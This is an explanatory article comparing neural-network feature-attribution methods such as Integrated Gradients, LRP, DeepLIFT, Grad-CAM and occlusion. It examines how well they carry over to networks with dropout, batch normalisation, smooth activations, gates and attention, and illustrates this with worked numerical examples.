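# Do feature-importance methods carry over across dropout, batch normalisation and new activation functions?

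## What feature-importance methods compute, and what the three components do

A feature-importance method (also called an attribution method) takes a trained neural network and one of its outputs, and gives each input feature a score for its contribution to that output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a heatmap. For a model that estimates insurance premiums, the features are entries in a customer's credit record. Developers use the scores to debug a network, and a doctor could use them to see which part of a scan led to a predicted diagnosis.

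Researchers derived many of these methods for networks made of layers of weighted sums, each followed by the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Other people then run the methods on networks with other parts. This often produces a plausible map, with the bright pixels on the dog and not on the lawn, but the map can still be wrong. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe a failure that produces no error message. One common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation assumes positive activations. If a network violates this assumption, especially at the output score, every score in the map may have its sign flipped. The map keeps its shape, but evidence for the class then looks like evidence against it.

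Feature-importance maps are hard to verify. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model, or either of these from side effects of altering the input. So it helps to know exactly what each method calculates and what it assumes.

### Six methods and one small unit

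A unit $j$ in a network multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a bias $b_j$, and applies an activation function $g$:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j)$$

Write $f(x)$ for the output under explanation, say the network's score for "cat", and $R_i$ for the score of input $i$.

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

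$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, gradient times input is the coefficient times the value, which people already inspect when they debug a regression. But in a deep network, the derivative only describes how the output changes close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though only $x$ could have changed the output.

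Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the features being absent (a black image, for instance). It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable network, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the path length of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the network's output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

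Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works differently. It places the output score at the top of the network and divides it backward, layer by layer, among the units that fed into it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP as a set of constraints that many propagation rules can satisfy. Their ε-rule divides each unit's score in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's sum:

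$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant ε stops the fraction from exploding when $z_j$ is close to zero. The z⁺ rule keeps only the positive contributions, with $w_{ij}^+$ for the positive part of the weight:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

A single linear unit with inputs $x = (3, 2)$, weights $(2, -1)$ and bias $-1$ outputs $6 - 2 - 1 = 3$. Input×Gradient gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the first input and $2 \times (-1) = -2$ for the second. IG with a baseline of zero gives the same values, because the gradient of a linear unit is constant. The ε-rule, with ε close to zero, also gives $\tfrac{6}{3}\times 3 = 6$ and $\tfrac{-2}{3}\times 3 = -2$. The z⁺ rule instead gives 3 and 0, assigning the whole output to the first input and nothing to the second, which lowered the output.

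*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives the z⁺ rule by finding a nearby input at which the unit's output is exactly zero and approximating the unit by a straight line from there. The search covers only the segment from the point where every input with a positive weight is set to zero, here $(0, 2)$, to the actual input, $(3, 2)$. The sum crosses zero at $(1.5, 2)$. The first input scores 3, the slope of 2 times the distance of 1.5. The second input scores 0 because it doesn't change along the segment. The method works because the sum at the segment's starting point is certain to be zero or below, provided that no input is negative and no bias is positive. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inputs to the higher layers meet the first condition. Ordinary training does nothing to keep biases from becoming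 positive, and Montavon and colleagues had to force them to be zero or below in their experiment with the one-layer network.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also works backward, but on differences. The user picks a reference input and the method records every activation for it. For a nonlinearity with input $z$ and output $y$, the rescale rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of differences from the reference:

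$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}, \qquad \Delta y = y - y^0, \quad \Delta z = z - z^0$$

DeepLIFT then uses a chain rule to multiply these ratios through the layers. A ratio can be nonzero where the derivative is zero, so DeepLIFT can still assign importance where an activation function is flat. The scores depend heavily on the choice of reference. Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-zero image for handwritten digits and background letter frequencies for DNA sequences.

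Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks only. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which are grids recording where in the image each learned feature appears, and weights each by the average gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$M_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k a_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions in the grid. The result is a coarse map of regions, and earlier layers affect it only through $A^k$.

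Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, does not open the network at all. It replaces feature $i$ with a baseline value and measures the drop:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Removing features or patches one at a time requires one run of the network for each, and the method fails when features are redundant. If an output saturates once $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 1, and both inputs equal 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero.

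Five of the six methods apply to the small unit; the exception is Grad-CAM, which needs feature maps. LRP appears with both rules. The right-hand columns show the results when a ReLU follows the sum. The output is 3 in both cases.

| Method (baseline or reference zero) | Linear unit: scores | Sum | Unit with ReLU: scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 6, −2 | 4 | 6, −2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6, −2 | 4 | 4.5, −1.5 | 3 |
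| LRP, ε-rule (ε near 0) | 6, −2 | 4 | 6, −2 | 4 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 6, −2 | 4 | 4.5, −1.5 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 6, −2 | 4 | 3, −2 | 1 |

Adding one ReLU makes methods that previously agreed give different scores. For the first quarter of IG's path, the sum is below zero and the gradient is zero, so IG's scores shrink by a quarter. DeepLIFT gives the same scores as IG by using a ratio of ¾. The Input×Gradient and ε-rule scores do not change. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that in ReLU networks, LRP without the stabiliser, applied to every layer, is identical to Input×Gradient, and the ε-rule is nearly identical. This is because a ReLU's output divided by its input always equals its slope, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Smooth activation functions do not have this property, so we should not expect the equality to hold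 when they replace ReLU.

### What the scores should satisfy

Completeness requires the scores to sum to the output, or to the output minus the baseline output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) writes the second form as $\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x')$. IG has this property for any function that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. In the table, the linear unit's baseline output is −1, so the scores should sum to 4. With the ReLU, the baseline output is 0 and the scores should sum to 3, but the Input×Gradient scores do not.

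Conservation is stricter, and belongs to LRP. The total has to stay the same at every layer on the way down:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Bach and colleagues show that their basic rule multiplies a unit's total score by $1 - b_j/z_j$, because the bias absorbs or adds some of the score. For the small unit, the factor is $1 + \tfrac{1}{3}$, which turns 3 into 4. The ε term also absorbs a little of the score.

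Neither property is much evidence that a map is good. Montavon and colleagues show this with two absurd methods that both conserve the total exactly. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels, whatever the image, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function get the same scores, even if they are built differently. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same answer whatever intermediate steps are used. Ratios of finite differences do not obey the chain rule in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues criticise both DeepLIFT and LRP for this reason. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) raises the same objection to any method that needs low-level changes for particular activation functions. Researchers disagree about how much the requirement matters, but it is relevant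 in practice because engineers routinely rewrite networks into equivalent ones.

Faithfulness, the property most users care about, is how well the scores match the effect that changing the inputs has on the model's output. A typical test randomises the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls. A large fall suggests that the method found pixels that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered image may be unlike any image in the training data, and that the output may fall for that reason alone. Researchers therefore estimate faithfulness with some error, unlike completeness, which they can prove or check by addition.

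### Dropout, batch normalisation and activation functions

The designers of all three components were trying to make networks train faster or predict better.

Dropout targets overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and poorly on anything new. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, removed each hidden unit at random with probability 0.5 every time they presented a training example. A unit then cannot rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, dropout in one layer cut their network's error from 48.6% to 42.4%. At test time they kept all the units and halved their outgoing weights, to compensate for twice as many being active. Current software generally does the rescaling during training instead. With drop probability $p$,

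$$\tilde{x}_j = \frac{m_j}{1-p}\, x_j, \qquad m_j = 1 \text{ with probability } 1-p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

At inference the layer then does nothing whatever: it returns its input.

Batch normalisation addresses slow and fragile training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, blamed the way each layer's inputs keep shifting while the layers below it learn. Their layer subtracts a mean μ from each activation, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β (δ is a small constant for numerical safety):

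$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}} + \beta$$

With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. The source of μ and σ² matters for explanation. During training, the layer computes them from the current batch of examples, so the network's output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. At inference, the layer uses fixed statistics stored during training. The formula is then just a multiplication and an addition, which can be merged into a neighbouring layer without changing what the network computes.

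Without nonlinear activation functions, a deep network would be equivalent to a single linear model. Older networks used sigmoid or tanh, which flatten out at both ends, so little gradient reaches the layers below. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, and Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, credit it with making fully supervised training of the best deep networks possible. The common alternatives to ReLU are smooth. In the table, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

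| Function | Formula | At $z=-1$ | At $z=0$ | At $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^z)$ | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | −0.16 | 0 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | −0.27 | 0 | 1.76 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, starting from dropout. GELU is the average output, $z\,\Phi(z)$, of a random gate that keeps the input $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)$ and otherwise outputs zero, so larger inputs survive more often. On CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, GELU had a median error of 7.89%, compared with 8.16% for ReLU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed the SiLU for game-playing agents in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. The SiLU has a minimum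 of about −0.28 near $z = -1.28$ and rises back toward zero as $z$ becomes more negative.

These details affect the derivations. Bach and colleagues justified their basic rule for tanh and ReLU by noting that both functions never decrease and are zero at zero. Softplus is not zero at zero. GELU and SiLU are, but they decrease over part of their input range. They also pass negative values to the next layer, whereas the z⁺ derivation assumes that its inputs are never negative.

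Researchers keep replacing network components because a swap takes little work and sometimes improves results. Ramachandran and colleagues automated the search for activation functions with a program that assembled candidates, trained a small network with each, and kept those with the best validation accuracy, without considering explainability. The best function they found, Swish, is $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, where β is a constant or a learned number (unrelated to the β of batch normalisation); with β = 1 it is the SiLU. Swish beat ReLU on all nine models in their comparison and takes one line of code to add. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) catalogues 400 activation functions, and *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes GELU as widely adopted. Normalisation layers also change for practical reasons. For example, *Normalization Propagation*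 (2016) offers a replacement for batch normalisation partly because batch normalisation cannot train on batches of one.

Ordinary software also has defaults suited to ReLU. Ramachandran and colleagues warn that some libraries switch off batch normalisation's scale γ by default. This is harmless before a ReLU, because the next layer's weights can absorb any positive scaling, but it is wrong before Swish. Explanation software probably has similar defaults.

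### What it means for a method to transfer

"Does LRP work on this network?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

In the weakest sense, a method carries over if it runs. IG and Input×Gradient need only gradients, which any trainable network supplies, and occlusion needs only outputs. LRP and DeepLIFT need a rule for every type of layer, and if the software lacks one, it must either stop or use a default.

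In a stronger sense, a method carries over only if it keeps the guarantee it was derived with. In the small unit from before, the second input could be −2 if it came from a batch-normalisation layer, though no ReLU can produce that value. The output is then $6 + 2 - 1 = 7$, and the second input raises it. The z⁺ formula still runs, but it gives the first input 7 and the second 0, because it uses the sign of the weight rather than the sign of the product. A version of the rule that keeps positive products, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues write it, gives 5.25 and 1.75. The two versions are identical on non-negative inputs, so a programmer testing on a ReLU network couldn't tell which one the library contains. The derivation also fails, since the output is not zero anywhere on the segment from $(0, -2)$ to $(3, -2)$. Both sets of scores add up to 7, so a check of the total would pass them.

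In the strongest sense, a method carries over if its scores still reflect what the network does, which is called faithfulness. Satisfying a guarantee is not enough for this, since the method that spreads its score evenly over all pixels does so without being faithful. It is not strictly necessary either, because occlusion's scores for the unit with a ReLU add up to 1 when the output is 3, yet each is still exactly the effect of removing that input.

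A component can affect a method's calculation on an existing network, but it can also change which network training produces, and that network may be easier or harder to explain with any method. Dropout has only the second effect, because at inference it returns its input unchanged and so cannot break any method's arithmetic. Hinton and colleagues found that first-layer features learned with dropout were simpler and looked like pen strokes, while those from standard training were difficult to interpret. A correct method should reflect this difference between the models.

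Batch normalisation and activation functions can change both what a network learns and how well a feature-importance method works on it. Suppose LRP produces a messier heatmap for a network trained with GELU than for one trained with ReLU. The LRP rule may be wrong for GELU, or the GELU network may rely on more scattered evidence, and the heatmaps alone don't show which. Testing the method requires holding the network's function fixed, for instance by comparing scores before and after merging a batch-normalisation layer. To measure a component's effect on the model, one has to train with and without it and use a method, such as occlusion, whose calculation is the same for both networks.

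## Choosing a method by what it assumes about the network

A good first step in applying a feature-importance method to an unfamiliar network is to list the operations between the input and the output of interest. Most software libraries can print a list of layers, but it tends to leave out additions, multiplications and reshaping written directly into the code, and methods often fail on these operations.

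EfficientNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, contains convolutions, batch normalisation, the SiLU activation function, average pooling and a final linear layer. It also contains gates, in which a small side branch computes a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map and the network multiplies the map by that number. IG, Grad-CAM and occlusion all run on this network without modification. LRP needs a rule for SiLU and another for dividing a score between a gate and the map it multiplies.

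Attention rollout is a further method, used for transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and mixes information between them through attention. In the standard form, the network computes a score for each pair of tokens, a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each token receives a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from all the tokens. Rollout treats the weights as the explanation, multiplying the matrices of these weights from successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the top. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, object that this leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, so rollout covers only part of the computation even in networks where it can be applied.

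| Method | What it needs from the network | Where the need goes unmet | What the user gets then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, IG | Derivatives that exist and are not zero almost everywhere; for IG's completeness, a continuous function | Decision trees, rounding, hard thresholds | Scores of zero, or a sum that misses the change in output |
| Grad-CAM | A late layer whose units still correspond to positions in the image | Tabular models, some newer vision transformers | A nearly uniform or misplaced map |
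| Attention rollout | Explicit softmax attention across all tokens, usually with a special token that collects information for the classifier | Convolutional networks, attention within local windows, attention without softmax | Nothing, or a product of matrices with no clear meaning |
| LRP | A propagation rule for every operation, and activations that meet each rule's conditions | Gates, attention, new normalisation layers and activation functions | An error, or a default rule applied without warning |
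| DeepLIFT | A rule for every operation, plus a reference input | The same places as LRP | The same as LRP |
| Occlusion and other perturbation methods | Access to outputs, and a sensible response to altered inputs | Networks that react to the replacement value itself | Plausible scores that partly reflect the replacement |

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) checked similar assumptions against seven types of image network: a convolutional network, the original vision transformer, and five later designs that add local windows, convolutions or attention that needs less computation. By their ratings, only access to outputs fully holds for all seven, rollout's assumption holds only for the original vision transformer, and classic LRP has the rules it needs only for the convolutional network. They are arguing for their own propagation method, and they are unfair to gradient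 methods when they claim that these "conserve nothing", because IG's scores do add up to the change in output. They also report that on EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form, Grad-CAM ran but returned a nearly uniform map, whose highest point landed on the object less often than a randomly placed point.

Derivatives can also exist and be useless. Suppose an output is 1 when $x > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so Input×Gradient gives zero. IG also gives zero, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 along its path. IG's completeness property holds only for continuous functions and fails here, so checking whether the scores add up to the change in output reveals the problem. Decision trees consist entirely of such jumps, and some neural networks contain them too, for instance where they round activations or send each token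 to a few selected sub-networks.

### One product, several answers

Gates and attention multiply activations by each other, whereas the original LRP rules cover weighted sums. A common extension divides the score of a product equally between its two factors. You and colleagues show what can go wrong with three numbers:

$$y = x_1 x_2 x_3, \qquad x = (2, 3, 4), \qquad y = 24$$

A network can compute this as $(x_1x_2)x_3$. The equal split then gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which passes 6 to each of its factors. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Both networks compute the same function, with the same output and gradients.

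For IG with a baseline of zero, the inputs at fraction α of the path are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha, 4\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is the product of the other two inputs, $12\alpha^2$. Its average over the path is 4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 8. The same calculation gives 8 for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Input×Gradient uses only the derivatives at the endpoint, which are 12, 8 and 6. Multiplying each by its input gives 24 for all three inputs.

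| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| IG from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Input×Gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Occlusion with zeros | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Occlusion gives each factor a score of 24 because setting any one of them to zero removes the whole output of 24. That score is correct for a user who wants to know what would happen without $x_1$. It doesn't suit a user who wants to divide a price or a risk score among its causes, because those shares must add up to the output and occlusion's scores add up to 72.

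### Should a network's layout affect the scores?

The methods in the two equal-split rows violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which makes no reference to the network's internal layout. They also point out that a network often has more parameters than its function requires, so two sets of weights can compute the same function, and training may arrive at either one depending on the random starting point. Any difference in scores between the two would then be due to that starting point.

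Their counterexample is a pair of small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs of $f$ and $g$ differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output zero, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At $(3, 1)$ both output 1. With a baseline of zero, IG gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$, because moving the 1 inside the inner ReLU changes the ratios of differences. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different attributions. This result must depend on the LRP variant, since the ε-rule, which matches Input×Gradient in ReLU networks, gives 3 and −1 for both.

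People who work on propagation methods reply that a network's structure is information a method should use. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents the use of internal structure as LRP's strength and credits it, along with well-chosen rules, for good explanations that take little computation. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes LRP-type methods as passing messages through the network, so its structure affects the scores by design. This argument has some merit, because propagation methods also score the units inside the network, and two networks that reach the same output through different intermediate quantities differ there.

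We can test both positions on the three-factor product. Suppose the inputs are the length, width and height of a box, and the network has a unit that computes the base area, 6, before multiplying it by the height, 4. It is fair to split the volume of 24 equally between area and height, and then to split the area's 12 equally between length and width. But the resulting scores credit the height with twice as much of the volume as the length, which is wrong because the function treats all three dimensions alike. The network's structure gives real information about the base-area unit but none about the relative importance of the inputs, and a heatmap shows only the inputs.

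*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* treats invariance as desirable and proposes canonisation to achieve it. In the example, replacing the two nested products with a single three-way product and giving each factor a third changes every score to 8, the same as IG's. This works because nested products have an obvious standard form. But canonisation only repairs patterns that someone has already identified. The networks $f$ and $g$ have no obvious standard form, since they differ in the position of a ReLU and neither contains two adjacent linear layers to merge.

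Some of these rewrites occur in real systems. If a transformer leaves out the softmax, its attention becomes a plain product of three matrices, which can be computed as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. The second usually takes less computation for long inputs. You et al. built both versions of a one-layer network of this kind for small images of handwritten digits. The LRP scores from the two versions were not fully correlated, and they agreed inconsistently with the effect of removing inputs.

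The z⁺ rule can fail much more badly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a version of the image classifier VGG19 in which each output depends on only one region of the image, so any score outside that region must be wrong. Adding a linear layer that left the function unchanged made the z⁺ rule move nearly all of the score to regions unconnected to the output. This can happen even in a tiny network with output $h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1 = x_1 + 100x_2$ and $h_2 = 100x_2$, so the output equals $x_1$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the z⁺ rule gives the whole score to $h_1$ because $h_2$ has a negative weight, then passes 99% of it to $x_2$. The ε-rule gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

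*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) discusses the γ-rule, a compromise between Input×Gradient and z⁺ that replaces each weight $w$ in the propagation formula with $w + \gamma w^+$. At γ = 0 the rule is Input×Gradient, and the maps are typically noisy. Raising γ favours positive contributions and can make the explanation more robust, and for very large γ the rule approaches z⁺. But raising γ to get cleaner maps also makes them depend on the network's layout. I don't think any setting avoids this trade-off, so the user has to pick a γ.

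A method that uses the network's structure may not use all of it. *When Explanations Lie* tested a range of methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward pass, including LRP, and found that the explanations from all of them except DeepLIFT did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. LRP's ε-rule cannot have this fault in a ReLU network, because there it depends on the gradient, which depends on every later weight. This suggests that the fault comes from rules that favour positive contributions. DeepLIFT passed the test despite violating implementation invariance, so the two faults need to be checked separately.

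If scores change when an engineer rewrites the code, at least one set of scores is misleading, and the maps don't show which. Requiring invariance still leaves more than one possible answer. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman that only methods that accumulate gradients along paths from baseline to input always satisfy invariance, completeness and two further conditions. Among these, IG is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. If averages over several paths are allowed, Shapley values also qualify. They switch the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, IG gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values give ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

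### Removing an input is not a neutral act

Occlusion and LIME use only the network's outputs, so they are implementation invariant and run on any network. LIME switches off random sets of image regions, records the outputs, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the scores. Neither method is automatically a safe choice for a new architecture, because most networks cannot process a missing input. The user has to replace it with something, and networks differ in how they react to the replacement.

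Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the difference on 10,000 ImageNet images. They removed increasing numbers of 16×16-pixel patches, either in random order or in order of salience. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. Deleting tokens is possible because a vision transformer turns each patch into a token and accepts any number of tokens.

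As patches were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These are plausible labels for a picture covered in black squares, which means that the network was responding to the squares. Its predictions changed rapidly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original prediction for much longer, and its mistakes stayed close in meaning to the original class.

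The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 perturbations per image and eight replacement colours, then compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the explanations were almost as inconsistent as random ones. On ViT-S, they necessarily agreed perfectly, because deleting a token involves no colour. Deleting tokens therefore removes the arbitrary choice of colour, but the rankings may still be wrong.

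The main comparison changes both the architecture and the way patches are removed. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. The bias was still much smaller than in ResNet-50, and deleting tokens reduced it further, so both contribute. The convolutional networks ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16 gave similar results to ResNet-50, as did other replacement colours. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but leaked information, because a person could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing also reduced the bias, but the explanations then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

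These results complicate using occlusion to compare networks trained with and without some component. One network may react more strongly to black squares, and the maps will then differ for that reason alone.

Vision transformers are not immune. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they black out irrelevant regions, the prediction flips to "healthy", with the tumour still in plain view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class $c$ on altered inputs, $p'_c$, and on the originals, $p_c$:

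$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

If a network predicts two classes equally often on clean images, but splits 90% to 10% on altered ones, the bias is about 0.37. If the frequencies do not change, it is zero. The measure compares only overall frequencies, so it would not detect a change that switched equal numbers of predictions from tumour to healthy and from healthy to tumour.

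Their remedy is a linear correction of the network's output scores, $Wz + b$, fitted so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the original prediction on the clean one. With two classes, it has six parameters. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, the correction consistently reduced the bias, and it often beat fine-tuning the whole network. LIME and SHAP (a method for estimating Shapley values) also ranked features better on the corrected brain-scan model, judged by whether the top features alone sustained the prediction. However, the correction is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the removed patches contained the tumour, so it could hide some real effects along with the spurious ones. The explanation also describes the corrected model, which may not be the one in use.

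Built-in handling of missing values doesn't reliably prevent the bias either. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, accepts missing entries directly, but Sridhar and colleagues found that using this feature worsened the bias on two of their three tabular datasets. The sensible precaution with any network is to remove random inputs from a few hundred examples and check whether the predictions are concentrated in a few classes.

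### What the scores cost, and what the baseline does to them

A backward method needs far fewer runs of the network than a perturbation method. The last column of the table is for an image of 224×224 pixels, which contains 196 patches of 16×16 pixels.

| Method | Runs of the network per explanation | For the example image |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, LRP | One forward and one backward pass | 1 of each |
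| DeepLIFT | The same, plus a forward pass for the reference | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| IG | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | 20 to 300 of each |
| Occlusion | One forward pass per feature, plus one for the original | 197 for patches, 50,177 for pixels |
| LIME | One forward pass per perturbation | 1,000 in the study by Jain and colleagues |
| Shapley values by sampling | One forward pass per feature for each sampled order | 196 per order for patches |

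Removing features one at a time is computationally prohibitive for a large language model with a long prompt, but not for a mid-sized image classifier, although You et al. call it prohibitive for modern deep networks. Jain et al. report that ResNet-50 processes a batch of 128 images in about 0.04 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, LIME's 1,000 perturbations take about a third of a second. Removing every pixel in turn would take only around 15 seconds, though removing a single pixel rarely changes the output enough to be informative.

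The number of steps IG needs depends on how sharply the network's output bends along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model, and they advise adding steps until the scores approximately add up to the change in output. For the three-factor product, their summation formula with 20 steps gives 8.61 for each input instead of 8, and the total is 25.83, nearly 8% too high. With 300 steps, the total is 24.12. Evaluating the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end brings even the 20-step total to within 0.1% of 24.

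More steps cannot compensate for a poor baseline. Suppose the baseline for the box in the earlier example is a unit cube, $(1, 1, 1)$, instead of a box with no volume. IG now gives 5.5, 8 and 9.5, which sum to the new difference of 23, and occlusion gives 12, 16 and 18. Both methods now rank three inputs that were equally important before, although the network and the input have not changed. Neither baseline is wrong, since all three dimensions are equally necessary for the box to have any volume, but the height has grown the most from the unit cube.

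IG multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so when the baseline is a black image, black pixels always score zero, even if the network recognised a black cat by them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that found IG's maps quite sensitive to the baseline colour. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. The first condition is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to give an "elephant" score of zero, and using it as the baseline would leave traces of the alteration in the map. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word's representation with a vector of zeros. No real word has that vector, but they found that it works well, and they attribute this to training, which tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

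### Which method to try first

The choice depends on the purpose as well as on the network. The table assumes a network in inference mode.

| Network | Purpose | Try first | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (a remote service), or decision trees | Any | Occlusion for a few features, LIME for many | Do predictions pile up in a few classes when random inputs go missing? |
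| Convolutional image classifier | Rough location of the evidence | Grad-CAM | Does the last feature map still have a spatial layout? |
| Any continuous, differentiable network | Shares of a numerical output | IG | Do the scores add up, and do they survive a second reasonable baseline? |
| ReLU network with standard layers | Many explanations at low cost, or scores for internal units | LRP or DeepLIFT, after canonisation | Do the scores stay the same after an equivalent rewrite? |
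| Vision transformer that accepts fewer tokens | Effect of removing a region | Occlusion by deleting tokens | Do predictions stay sensible when random tokens go missing? |
| Transformer with long inputs | Ranking of tokens at low cost | Input×Gradient, or LRP with rules made for transformers | Does the ranking agree with removal on a small sample? |
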